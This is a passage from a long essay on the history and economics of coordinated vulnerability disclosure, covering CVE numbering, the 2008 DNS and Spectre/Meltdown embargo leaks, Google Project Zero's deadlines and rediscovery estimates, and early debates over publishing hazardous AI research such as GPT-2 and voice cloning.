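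Before publication the flaw gets a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that MITRE started in 1999. The number consists of a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2008-1447. Administrators can use it to tell that two differently worded warnings concern the same flaw. CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers, and many of them are vendors numbering flaws in their own products, which gives those vendors some say over whether a flaw enters the catalogue. CERT/CC assigns the number itself when no affected vendor has this authority, or when a vendor with that authority declines to use it.

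Finally the vendor publishes an advisory, which lists the affected versions and explains what users should do. It usually includes a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated with a system maintained by the international Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). The finder ideally publishes her own account on the same day. If CERT/CC handled the case, it also publishes a note. A vendor that disagrees can have its statement included in the note but can't stop its publication. Users then have to install the fix.

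A vendor can go silent at any point before this. If the finder never gets an answer, she can ask a coordinator to try or publish on her own. CERT/CC says vendors often become easier to reach after someone has published without them once or twice. If the vendor answered at first and then stopped, CERT/CC considers it unresponsive once attempts to reach it have failed for at least two weeks and either the agreed date has passed or, if there was no date, six weeks have passed since its last reply. The finder may then publish, preferably after sending the vendor a copy a few days ahead. If the vendor has a history of threatening people, she can stay anonymous and have a coordinator pass the report on.

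Whatever the parties agreed, an embargo also ends when the flaw becomes public or evidence appears that attackers are using it. Everyone involved should then publish the advice they have, even if the fix is unfinished.

None of these rules can make a vendor write a fix. The finder's leverage is still the ability to publish, which 8lgm used on SCO in 1994.

### Which order of events counts as success

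Researchers can check whether events happened in a sensible order even without a count of break-ins. *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?* (Householder and Spring, 2022) bases a measure of CVD on this idea. It reduces each case to six events: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, users install the fix, the public learns of the flaw, someone publishes an exploit, and attacks begin.

CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* models disclosure as six events, which could occur in 720 orders. A vendor must know of a flaw before it can fix it, and the fix must exist before anyone can install it, which leaves 120 orders. The model also assumes that the public learns of the flaw no later than when an exploit is published, and that the vendor learns of it no later than the public does, which leaves 70.

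To rank the 70 histories, Householder and Spring chose twelve preferences about which of two events should come first. CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* lists them. One is that a fix should be ready before the public learns of the flaw. The best history satisfies all twelve, and its events come in the order given above. In the worst, which satisfies none, attacks come first, followed by the exploit, public knowledge, the vendor's knowledge, the fix and its installation.

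The best history is often unachievable, because users seldom install a fix for a flaw they haven't heard of. It is more realistic when the vendor runs the software itself, as with an online service, and can install the fix before announcing the flaw. For most other products, a good result is that a fix is available on the day the public learns of the flaw. Users then have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw.

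If luck alone decided the order of events, with each possible next event equally likely, the vendor would have a 1/3 chance of learning of the flaw before the public did and before an exploit appeared. The fix would then have a 1/3 chance of being ready before either of those things happened. The chance of both is 1/9, or about 11%, which matches the figure in CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories*. The chance that users had also installed the fix before either happened is 1/27, or about 4%.

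CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* covers 2,694 flaws that Microsoft patched between March 2017 and May 2020. In 97% of cases, a fix was ready before the public knew about the flaw. In 99%, a fix was ready before anyone had observed attacks, compared with the 37.5% expected by chance.

These figures are good, but luck is a low standard for one of the world's largest security teams, and a comparison with vendors that ignore private reports would be more informative. The data also omit flaws that Microsoft did not patch and attacks that nobody noticed. Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) applied the same model to flaws from many vendors and found that disclosure was generally less skilful. Still, it seems a competent vendor with a private report can usually release a fix first. Embargoes that involve many vendors are harder, and two of them show how they fail.

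### The DNS flaw of 2008

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as www.example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. A server called a resolver looks up the address and stores it for a while. In 2008 many resolvers accepted any answer that carried the same identifying number as their question, and there were only 65,536 such numbers. An attacker could send forged answers and try to match the number before the real answer arrived. But if the real answer arrived first, the resolver stored it, often for a day, and the attacker had to wait before trying again.

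Early that year the American researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to avoid the wait. The attacker asks the resolver for names that don't exist, such as 1.example.com and 2.example.com, so that each request starts a new race. Each forged answer also contains a false address for the server in charge of example.com. A single win lets the attacker control where the resolver sends everyone looking up that domain, and an attacker could often manage this within minutes.

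The weakness lay in the design of DNS, so most vendors' products had it. Kaminsky told Paul Vixie, who had been one of CERT/CC's reluctant defenders in 1994 and whose organisation now maintained the most widely used DNS server. On 31 March, sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters and agreed on a repair and a joint release. CERT/CC helped bring in other vendors, and the vendors released their patches together on 8 July.

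The repair made resolvers send each question from a randomly chosen port, one of tens of thousands of numbered channels on a computer, so a forged answer had to match the port as well as the identifying number. This raised the number of possible combinations from 65,536 to as many as four billion. The repair also helped conceal the flaw. Random ports protect against many kinds of forgery, so an attacker who compared the old program with the new one could not easily tell which kind Kaminsky had found.

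Kaminsky planned to explain the flaw at the Black Hat conference on 6 August and asked other researchers not to speculate in public before then. Some of them doubted that he had found anything new, so he briefed a few sceptics privately. On 21 July the researcher Thomas Dullien, who had not been briefed, published a guess that was close to correct. The security firm Matasano, where someone had been briefed, accidentally posted an explanation it had prepared. Matasano soon took it down, but others had copied it, and working exploits were public within two days. Administrators had 13 days to install the patch before the details came out, instead of the 29 they had been promised.

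The vendors' embargo held for more than three months, but the later attempt to announce the flaw while withholding its details failed. The announcement told every capable researcher that something was seriously wrong with DNS, which was enough to start them looking. In 2000, rain forest puppy had called this kind of partial announcement futile for much the same reason. "Futile" seems too strong here, since even 13 days gave many administrators time to patch.

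The leak also shows a limit of Householder and Spring's model, which records the order of events but not the time between them, while an embargo is mostly an attempt to gain time. The DNS case satisfies nine of the twelve preferences if installation counts as the last event, because many resolvers were still unpatched when attacks began. It would probably have satisfied the same nine if the secret had lasted until 6 August.

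### Spectre and Meltdown, 2017 to 2018

Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker's program can detect those traces by timing its memory reads, and so work out passwords and other secrets it has no permission to see. Meltdown used this method to read the operating system's memory, mainly on Intel processors. Spectre made other programs reveal their data and affected chips based on designs from Intel, AMD and Arm.

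Jann Horn of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, reported the problem to the three companies on 1 June 2017. Other researchers, including a group at Graz University of Technology, found one or both flaws independently over the following months. Nobody could replace the world's processors, so the makers of operating systems, browsers and cloud services had to change their software. Project Zero did not publish at its usual 90-day deadline, and the companies agreed to disclose the flaws on 9 January 2018.

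The embargo ended six days early, after 216 days. The developers of Linux, an open-source operating system, do much of their work in public, and late in 2017 outsiders noticed them rushing through a large change to how Linux manages memory, without a convincing explanation. On 26 December an AMD engineer wrote on a public mailing list that AMD's processors did not need the change, and the reason he gave pointed to speculative execution, the guessing described above. On 2 January the technology site *The Register* reported that Intel's chips had a serious design flaw. By the next day an outside researcher had reproduced the attack, and Google and the other finders published their findings.

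People then argued about who had been told. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had known for months and had protected much of their cloud services, while many smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws from the news. The volunteers behind FreeBSD, another open-source operating system, heard only in late December. Intel had not told the US government, and later explained to Congress that it had seen no sign of attacks. Journalists reported that Intel had told some Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba. This raised worries that the Chinese government could have learned of the flaws before the US government did, though nobody showed that it had. CERT/CC had not been told either. Its first public notice recommended replacing the processor, but it soon changed this advice to installing updates.

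Intel's apparent rule was to tell those who could help write or test the fix. This is a sensible way to keep a secret, but it also gave the largest companies a long head start over their competitors. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* discusses how to justify telling one service provider and not another, but gives no general answer. CERT/CC suggests that the participants might as well publish once it becomes too complicated to work out who knows what.

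### Why large embargoes leak

The arithmetic is the same as for the unilateralist's curse. CERT/CC supposes that each party has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking during a case. The chance that nobody leaks is then about 99% with 10 parties, 90% with 100, and 37% with 1,000. When a flaw in Log4j, a component used in a huge number of programs, came to light in 2021, CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors and believed that it had missed some. On the same assumption, a secret shared among that many would leak about 81% of the time.

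Time matters in the same way. If each of n parties has a chance q of leaking in any given month, the chance that the secret survives for T months is

(1 − q)^(nT).

The risk of a leak depends on the number of parties multiplied by the number of months, so halving the embargo helps as much as halving the number of parties. If 100 parties know a secret and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in any month, the secret has about a 90% chance of lasting one month and about a 50% chance of lasting seven. CERT/CC prefers to shorten the embargo, because telling fewer parties means leaving out vendors whose customers are at risk.

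The formula ignores that parties differ in how careful they are and that each may contain dozens of people who know. More importantly, the trouble in both 2008 and 2018 started when outsiders guessed from what they could see, and insiders then accidentally confirmed or narrowed the guess. No insider set it off by giving the secret away on purpose. A larger circle makes such accidents more likely, because more people are writing patches and explaining odd changes to colleagues. Open-source projects, even small ones, also increase the risk if they have to prepare the fix in public.

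Rule-writers have since paid more attention to such cases. Earlier guidance mostly dealt with one finder and one vendor, as PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses* noted when FIRST updated its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). A technical report from ISO/IEC (2022) extended the two international standards to multi-party disclosure. CERT/CC advises finders and vendors to consider a shorter embargo when more parties are involved. This is sound advice for preventing leaks, but it is hard to follow because a flaw that affects many vendors often lies deep in a shared design and takes longer to repair.

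## Publication deadlines and what they achieved, 2004 to 2025

A disclosure deadline restrains both the finder, who has to wait, and the vendor, which can no longer keep the flaw secret by doing nothing. CERT/CC had used such deadlines since 2000, and around 2004 economists began to ask how long the wait should be.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models disclosure as a game between a vendor and a planner such as CERT/CC. The planner sets a protected period before the flaw is published, and the vendor, knowing its length, decides when to release a patch. Patching faster costs the vendor more, while delay mostly hurts its customers, and the vendor bears only part of their losses. During the protected period, attackers can use the flaw only if they find it themselves, which becomes more likely over time. After publication, any of them can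 use it. In this model, a vendor with no deadline patches too late, and the planner does best by setting a protected period longer than zero but shorter than the vendor would like.

A much simpler version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a secret flaw costs customers 1 unit a day on average, that everyone installs the patch at once, and that producing a patch in t days costs the vendor 8,100/t units. The total cost to everyone is

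8,100/t + t,

which is lowest at 90 days, when it comes to 180 units. But if the vendor bears only a quarter of its customers' losses, it minimises 8,100/t + t/4 instead. It takes 180 days, and the total cost rises to 225.

Now suppose the finder announces that she will publish the flaw on day 90. Publication would raise customers' losses to 10 units a day until a patch arrives, and the vendor would bear 2.5 of those units. Delaying the patch from day 90 to day 91 would save the vendor only about 1 unit of engineering cost, so it releases the patch on day 90, and the finder never has to publish an unfixed flaw.

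This works only if the vendor believes the finder will publish. If it puts the probability of publication at q, it expects losses of 1 + 9q units a day after the deadline and bears a quarter of them. Meeting the deadline is worthwhile for the vendor only if q is at least 1/3. If the finder often grants extensions, the vendor may well put q below that.

The deadline can also be too short. If she chose day 45, it would be cheaper for the vendor to miss the date and patch on about day 57. Customers would be exposed to a published flaw for 12 days, and the total cost would be about 306 units, higher than with no deadline.

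Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, objected that Arora and colleagues had not weighed the harm of early publication against the chance that an attacker would rediscover the flaw. He also described a model by Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan in which the best deadline depends on how hard the patch is to write, how dangerous the flaw is, and who uses the product, so no single deadline suits every flaw.

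### From 60 days to 90

In *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010), Google's security team complained that vendors were using the principles of "responsible" disclosure to put off fixes indefinitely, sometimes for years. The team proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing a critical flaw in widely used software. The finder could adjust the deadline to the difficulty of the fix and set a much shorter one if attackers seemed to know about the flaw already. If the vendor missed the deadline, the finder would publish an analysis of the flaw along with any workarounds.

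In September 2010 Google added that it had set the 60 days by asking how long users should remain unaware of a critical flaw before they would be better off knowing, so that they could switch off a service or restrict access to it. It said the deadline was not meant to punish slow vendors. This argument is separate from the one about incentives, and it would apply even to a vendor working as fast as it could. But it assumes that users can act on the disclosure. A reader replied that most home users don't follow security lists, and that many companies have to test a change before they make it. Another pointed out that some equipment in critical infrastructure needs a new safety certificate after any change, which can take much longer than 60 days.

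In 2013, Google asked vendors to respond within seven days to critical flaws under active attack, iTnews reported in *Google: Respond in a week to vulnerabilities*. In 2014 it founded Project Zero, which gave every vendor 90 days. According to Google Project Zero (2019), Google's researchers had previously let vendors set the disclosure date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed.

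The 90-day deadline was longer than the one proposed in 2010 but much less negotiable. Tim Willis of Project Zero later defended the uniform rule as simple, consistent and fair, and wanted the team to apply deadlines predictably, "without fear or favour" (Willis 2020). A uniform deadline will be too long for some flaws and too short for others, as the model of Cavusoglu and colleagues implies, but it keeps the threat of publication believable. A finder who sets a different deadline for each flaw has to rely on the vendor for much of the information, and the vendor has a reason to exaggerate how hard the flaw is to fix.

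Google has extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases. One extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, four were for flaws in Samsung's Exynos phone modems that an attacker could exploit over the internet, and four were for flaws already under attack, which had a seven-day deadline. So Google mostly made exceptions when publishing the details would have been unusually dangerous or a fix unusually hard.

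### The quarrel with Microsoft

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. In January 2015 it asked Google to withhold details of a Windows flaw until Tuesday the 13th, when the fix was due. Google's Project Zero published the details on Sunday the 11th, when its 90-day deadline expired. It was the second time Project Zero had published an unfixed Microsoft flaw, and it did the same to Apple less than two weeks later, according to eWeek.

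Chris Betz of Microsoft replied in *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015) that the decision felt less like a principle than a "gotcha". He thought finders should work with the vendor until a fix was ready, however long that took, unless the vendor stopped responding or attacks had begun. He wrote that almost no privately reported flaws were exploited before the fix, whereas criminals more often attacked flaws that someone had published first.

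Betz gave no figures, and the comparison, like Culp's list of worms, leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. Finders also sometimes publish early because attacks have already begun, which would make early publication look dangerous even if it had no effect.

Microsoft had a good point in this case. The fix was finished and had a release date, so publishing two days early could not speed it up. Google's only answer was that if it waited two days for Microsoft, it would have to decide how long to wait for the next vendor. Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015) accused Microsoft of having used its power ten years earlier to force its own self-serving disclosure policy on the industry. Virus Bulletin (2015), without siding with Microsoft, was uncomfortable with Google "unilaterally deciding" what was best for the internet.

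The following month, Google (2015) introduced a 14-day grace period for vendors that told it before the deadline that they would release a patch on a specific day within those two weeks. Deadlines that fell on a weekend or an American public holiday would move to the next working day. The grace period prevented the most wasteful kind of early publication, shortly before a scheduled patch. It did so without opening the deadline to negotiation, because the vendor had to name a date and the maximum extension was the same for everyone. Google called its 90-day deadline a middle course. CERT/CC allowed 45 days, Yahoo allowed 90, and the Zero Day Initiative, a company-run programme that buys flaws and reports them to vendors, allowed 120.

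### 90 + 30

Until 2020, Project Zero usually published the details of a flaw as soon as a fix came out, or on day 90 if none did. A quick fix therefore led to quick publication, before many users had installed the patch. For flaws reported from January 2020, Project Zero tried waiting the full 90 days regardless of when the fix arrived. Willis hoped that vendors would release patches earlier to give their users more time to install them, and that they would use the remaining days to look for related flaws instead of "papering over the cracks".

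Project Zero's previous policy didn't work very well. Willis (2021) reported no significant change in how quickly vendors produced patches, and vendors still complained that the details appeared too soon. So Project Zero separated the time for writing a patch from the time for installing it. Under the "90+30" rule, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix if the vendor releases one within 90 days, and on day 90 otherwise. If a vendor uses the grace period, those days are subtracted from the 30.

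| Vendor releases a fix on | Details published, until 2019 | Details published, 2020 trial | Details published, from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | about day 20 | day 90 | day 50 |
| Day 90 | day 90 | day 90 | day 120 |
| Day 100, with grace period | some time after the fix | day 100 | day 120 |
| Never | day 90 | day 90 | day 90 |

The new rule removed the reward that the 2020 trial had offered for early fixes. A vendor that patched on day 20 had 70 days before publication in 2020 but only 30 from 2021, the same as a vendor that patched on day 90. Vendors had hardly responded to the reward, so removing it probably did little harm. The greater harm was to defenders, who would wait longer for the details they use to test patches and detect attacks, as Willis acknowledged. He presented the rule as a starting point that Project Zero would tighten, perhaps to 84 days plus 28 in 2022. Project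 Zero never made that change, and the rule was still 90+30 in 2025.

By then Project Zero was more worried about a delay that earlier rules had largely ignored. It was finding many flaws in chips and their drivers, which other companies build into phones and other devices. When a chip maker fixes a driver, the phone maker still has to add the fix to its own software before users can install it. Willis (2025) called this delay the "upstream patch gap". The 90-day deadline does little to shorten it, because the deadline applies to the chip maker, and Project Zero may publish the details while the phone maker is still working on its update.

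In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announced, within about a week of each report, which vendor had received it, which product was affected, and when the deadline would expire. A phone maker could then ask its supplier what fixes to expect. Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws, joined the trial. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page showed the trial still running on 3 November 2026, with 90-day deadlines for flaws reported a few days earlier.

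Willis denied that these notices would help attackers, calling them "an alert, not a blueprint". Dan Kaminsky's partial announcement of the DNS flaw in 2008 had helped an outsider guess the details, but it concerned a serious weakness in the design of a single system, and researchers could study the patches. An attacker learns little from a notice that someone has found a flaw in one of Apple's image libraries, because he would probably have assumed that anyway. The notices could still draw some attention to less familiar products, and Willis accepted that they would be a nuisance for vendors that have no other companies to warn.

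Google competes with many of these vendors, and this remained contentious. Ian McKellar, a reader of Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), argued that Google gains whenever people lose confidence in a rival's products. He also noted that about half of the flaws then on the list were in Google's own products, and thought Project Zero's credibility depended on holding Google to the same rules.

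### Fix times

By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws under a 90-day deadline, excluding those that vendors declined to fix. It had published 95 of them without a patch, so vendors had met the deadline in 95.5% of cases. This rate is impressive, but it counts fixes made during the grace period as successes, so it overstates how often vendors fixed flaws within 90 days.

Project Zero also gives figures for the period since the grace period began on 13 February 2015, and subtracting these from its totals gives the earlier figures. Before that date, it had reported 204 flaws and published 35 without a patch, so vendors fixed 83% in time. Since then, vendors have fixed 85% of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 12% in the grace period, leaving 3% unpatched. The share of missed deadlines fell from 17% to 3% mainly because vendors got two more weeks, so the fall is poor evidence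 that they got faster. They may still have done so, because a vendor that can have two more weeks may plan to use them.

The average time to fix is better evidence. Schoen (2022), also of Project Zero, found that the average fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. Over the three years, Linux developers took 25 days on average, Google 44, Apple 69, Microsoft 83 and Oracle 109. Oracle's figure is based on only seven flaws.

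Schoen warned that the choice of targets could explain some of the improvement, since Project Zero's researchers pick what to study. His figures allow a partial check. If Project Zero had reported the 2019 mix of flaws from Apple, Microsoft, Google, Linux and everyone else, and each group had fixed them at its 2021 speed, the average would have been 53 days. That is almost exactly the actual 2021 average, so the shift between these groups explains almost none of the improvement. However, about two thirds of the improvement comes from "everyone else", dozens of vendors whose average fell from 63 days to 29, and Project Zero may have looked at faster vendors within that group. Apple's average fell by 7 days and Microsoft's by 9.

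None of these figures has a comparison group of vendors without a deadline. Project Zero's best evidence for such a comparison is its researchers' earlier experience of six-month waits, together with one unnamed vendor whose response to flaws in the same product became 40% faster over seven years. Project Zero also understands that some vendors handle its reports before those that have no deadline. If so, part of the speed comes from making other finders' reports wait longer. If every finder set deadlines, as Project Zero would like, its reports would lose this advantage, and vendors could keep up only by hiring more people or working more efficiently.

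In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) compared published flaws with secret ones across many vendors. They used records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company behind Bugtraq, to estimate the chance that a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw would do so on a given day. Publication multiplied that chance by nearly 2.5. For example, a vendor with a 1% daily chance of releasing a patch would take 100 days on average if the flaw stayed secret, but about 40 days once it was published.

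The flaws that people publish early are not a random sample. Severe flaws may be both published and patched sooner, which would exaggerate the effect, so the researchers allowed for severity. Frustrated finders may also publish flaws in slow vendors' products, which would hide some of the effect. I would not expect these biases to account for all of an effect as large as a factor of two and a half.

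### Attacks after publication

Faster patches help users less if publication also leads to more attacks. According to Ozment, an early version of the patch-speed research found that immediate publication made vendors more likely to release a patch at all but also increased attacks, so users might be worse off overall.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, studied attacks on honeypots, decoy computers that record what intruders do. On average, flaws with a published patch attracted more attacks than either secret flaws or published flaws without a patch. When a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. This supports Strickland's 1994 claim that a patch reveals the flaw even if nobody publishes the details. It also means that a vendor cannot avoid the danger of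 publication by fixing the flaw quietly.

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraș (2012) searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. The attacks had gone on for 312 days on average before disclosure, and the number of attacks then grew by as much as 100,000 times. Both sides of the old argument can use these results. Secret attacks can last a long time, as Schneier had feared, but they seem to reach few people compared with the attacks that follow publication, which was Culp's concern.

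Project Zero argues that its publications do little harm even when no patch exists. It usually publishes only one of the several flaws that an attacker needs to take over a modern device, and anyone skilled enough to supply the others could probably have managed without its help. Patches also tend to arrive soon after a missed deadline. The argument is plausible for browsers and phones, which have several layers of defence, but it would not have applied to the DNS flaw, which was enough on its own for an attack.

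### Whether finding flaws pays

Finders report flaws so that vendors can fix them before attackers find them. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) questioned the assumption, shared by both sides of the disclosure debate, that attackers would find those flaws on their own. If attackers would never have found a particular flaw, reporting it leads to a patch that shows them how to break into the machines of the many users who install it late.

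The argument comes down to a simple inequality. Let B be the harm from attacks that follow disclosure, mainly to people who are slow to install the patch. Let A be the additional harm if an attacker finds the flaw first and uses it secretly until someone notices. If an honest finder discloses the flaw, the harm is B. If she does not, an attacker finds it with probability p and the harm is then A + B. Disclosure does less harm only if

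p > B/(A + B).

If A and B are equal, p has to exceed 50%. Rescorla thought p was low. He also thought A was limited, because an attacker who kept using a secret flaw would soon break into a computer that somebody was watching.

Rescorla based the low value of p on how slowly software runs out of flaws. He counted the flaws found in four operating systems and saw no significant decline over time. He also examined the ages of 1,391 flaws found between 1997 and 2002. Even on the more optimistic model, finding half of the flaws in a group took about two and a half years. If so many remain, two people searching at random will seldom find the same one.

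Ozment summarised this work and thought the data were poor, as Rescorla had partly acknowledged. The database left out some flaws, and its dates could be wrong by months. It also didn't record how many people were searching, so a steady number of discoveries might mean that more people were finding fewer flaws each. Ozment tracked flaws in one version of OpenBSD, an operating system, and found signs that the flaws were running out. With more data, he and Stuart Schechter later found that the decline started later and was slower than he had first estimated.

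The more serious problem is that people don't search for flaws at random. They use similar tools, read the same research and look at the same popular products. A team at Google and another at the Finnish firm Codenomicon found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other, although it had been in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for years.

### Estimates of rediscovery

Ozment found that Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 credited more than one finder just under 8% of the time, according to *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017). This count probably misses some cases, because nobody has much reason to report a flaw again once a patch is out.

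Herr and colleagues looked for duplicate reports among more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL. They found a rediscovery rate of 12.7% overall, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. They had originally published higher figures, including 19.6% for 2016, but revised them after learning that some of Chrome's duplicates came from Google's automated testing system, or from one person reporting the same flaw more than once.

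In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 exploits from a private group that developed them and kept the underlying flaws secret. Flashpoint reports that, on average, 6.9 years passed between the private discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of a stockpile of such flaws in a year.

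These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different flaws. Herr and colleagues counted flaws in products that had reward programs and many people looking for flaws. Ablon and Bogart's group had chosen flaws that it could turn into reliable exploits, and had reason to favor those that others would overlook. Ablon and Bogart's method also could not count outsiders who found a flaw and kept it secret, as a careful attacker would. Herr and colleagues mostly counted honest finders, so neither study measured how often attackers rediscover flaws.

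For Rescorla's question, the relevant p is the chance of rediscovery over the whole time people use the software. Over ten years, p is about 46% at an annual rate of 6% and about 89% at 20%. If A and B are equal, Rescorla's conclusion narrowly holds at the lower estimate but not at the higher one. Bilge and Dumitraș's figure of 312 days also suggests that secret attacks last longer than Rescorla assumed, although they may reach few victims.

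The length of a deadline depends on a much shorter period. If r is the chance of rediscovery in a year and stays constant, the chance that someone finds the flaw again within d days is

1 − (1 − r)^(d/365).

The chance that someone else rediscovers a flaw within 90 days is about 1.5% if the annual rate is 6%, and about 5.4% if it is 20%. Cutting the deadline to 30 days would reduce these figures to about 0.5% and 1.8%. This is a small gain for a single flaw, and a rushed patch could easily cancel it. At these rates, the main benefit of a 90-day deadline is that it prevents delays of a year or more. But the chances add up over many reports. If all 2,131 of Project Zero's flaws had stayed secret for 90 days, other people would have rediscovered about 32 at the lower rate and 114 at the higher one.

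The constant rate is probably wrong for the first few weeks. For Chrome and Android, Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. In Android, about 13% of all flaws were rediscovered within that month, while the formula gives 1.8% for 30 days at 20% a year. Fixes may explain part of this pattern, since they stop later finders from reporting the same flaw. But the pattern would also appear if a new tool or technique led several people to the same flaw at about the same time, and in that case the early weeks of an embargo would be riskier than a yearly average suggests.

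The conclusion changes if rediscovery becomes much faster. At a hypothetical rate of 20% a month, someone else would find the flaw within 30 days 20% of the time and within 90 days about 49% of the time. A 30-day deadline might then be worth having even if vendors missed it fairly often.

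## First debates on publishing hazardous AI research, 2018 to 2022

A disclosure deadline is useful only if someone can use the time before it to make people safer. Around 2018, AI researchers began to ask whether anyone could do this if they delayed publishing their own dangerous results. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested that some AI findings might be delayed for security reasons, and recommended that anyone who borrowed practices such as responsible disclosure explain why publicly. A year later, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, and called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

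OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and released it using arguments familiar from Bugtraq: that attackers could build such a model anyway, that defenders needed to study it, and that "security through obscurity" did not work. Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped to reproduce GPT-2, complained that OpenAI was waiting several months to release its model, while people who found software flaws often waited about one month to disclose them. Both sides relied on the computer security precedent without showing that it applied to AI.

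In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and other organisations, held a dinner at which guests played the review panel of an imaginary company and decided whether to publish invented breakthroughs, such as a program that finds software vulnerabilities automatically. In *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley called the comparison with software "not exact", because few bugs are as widespread and structural as the problem of synthetic video. They still found it helpful to ask how much notice defenders would need. In a short survey of 20 AI researchers after the dinner, which they described as unscientific, one group preferred openness in almost all cases, another thought review before publication might be useful, and a third favoured sharing within trusted groups.

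### Who gains from a publication

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) replaced the analogy to computer security with a list of factors for judging whether publishing a piece of knowledge would, on balance, increase or reduce deliberate misuse. They left out the other benefits of open science, so a paper could increase misuse on balance and still be worth publishing.

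Publication helps attackers less if they would have had the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call "counterfactual possession". They might discover it themselves or get it from other attackers. Publication also helps less if attackers can't use it. Some don't follow research or wouldn't understand it, and some publications are useless without a large further investment. Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers, since the design of a detector shows them what to avoid.

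Publication most helps people who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 5% chance of using a published method and no chance of working it out alone. For a moderately skilled attacker the figures are 60% and 10%, and for an expert 95% and 90%. Publication adds 5 percentage points for the novice, 50 for the moderately skilled attacker and 5 for the expert. If the researchers also release an easy-to-use program that raises the novice's chance to 60%, novices gain most, and there are usually many more of them. The scientific idea in a paper mainly helps capable groups that came close to discovering it, the code helps less skilled people, and the trained model helps those who can't afford to train one.

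Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to set aside a common argument against withholding, that another group will soon publish the same thing, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Their rule resembles the deference that Bostrom and colleagues recommended, and it prevents a circular argument in which each of five laboratories publishes because the other four are about to. But a laboratory that followed the rule literally could end up withholding something that is certain to appear next week, which would protect almost nobody.

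The same questions apply to defenders, namely whether they already had the knowledge and whether they can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe add three factors: how many people will look for a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. A weakness in either of the last two can cancel most of the benefit. A patch that stops 90% of attacks and reaches 80% of users prevents 72% of the harm. A detector that catches half of all fakes but runs on only 10% of phone calls prevents 5%.

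### A software bug and a cloned voice

The flaw in the file-sharing program does well on this test. The vendor may not know about the flaw and, once told, can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and many users will receive it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe add that attackers are fairly likely to find such a flaw themselves, because finding a bug is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. They conclude that there is a reasonable case for publishing software vulnerabilities, at least after the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

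The point about attackers is the weaker part of this case. At the rediscovery rates estimated for software, an attacker may well take years to find a particular flaw. In 2020 the argument rested mainly on the patch, but Coopersmith (2026) reports in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that some maintainers now assume others can easily find any flaw that AI has found.

Suppose a researcher has built a program that can copy anyone's voice from a short recording. Criminals have already used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful, deeply ingrained and impossible to remove with an update. Few people outside AI research could have invented the method, but more could rebuild it from a paper, and almost anyone could use a finished program. Some defenders would be large technology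 companies whose own AI researchers might have had the idea without the publication.

People often replied that publishing the program would help others build detectors. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that this would be enough. Grover could detect its own fake articles, but when its creators used the detector to remove the ones it caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many of them. Even an accurate detector of cloned voices might require monitoring private calls, would need a lot of computing power, and would sometimes flag ordinary conversations.

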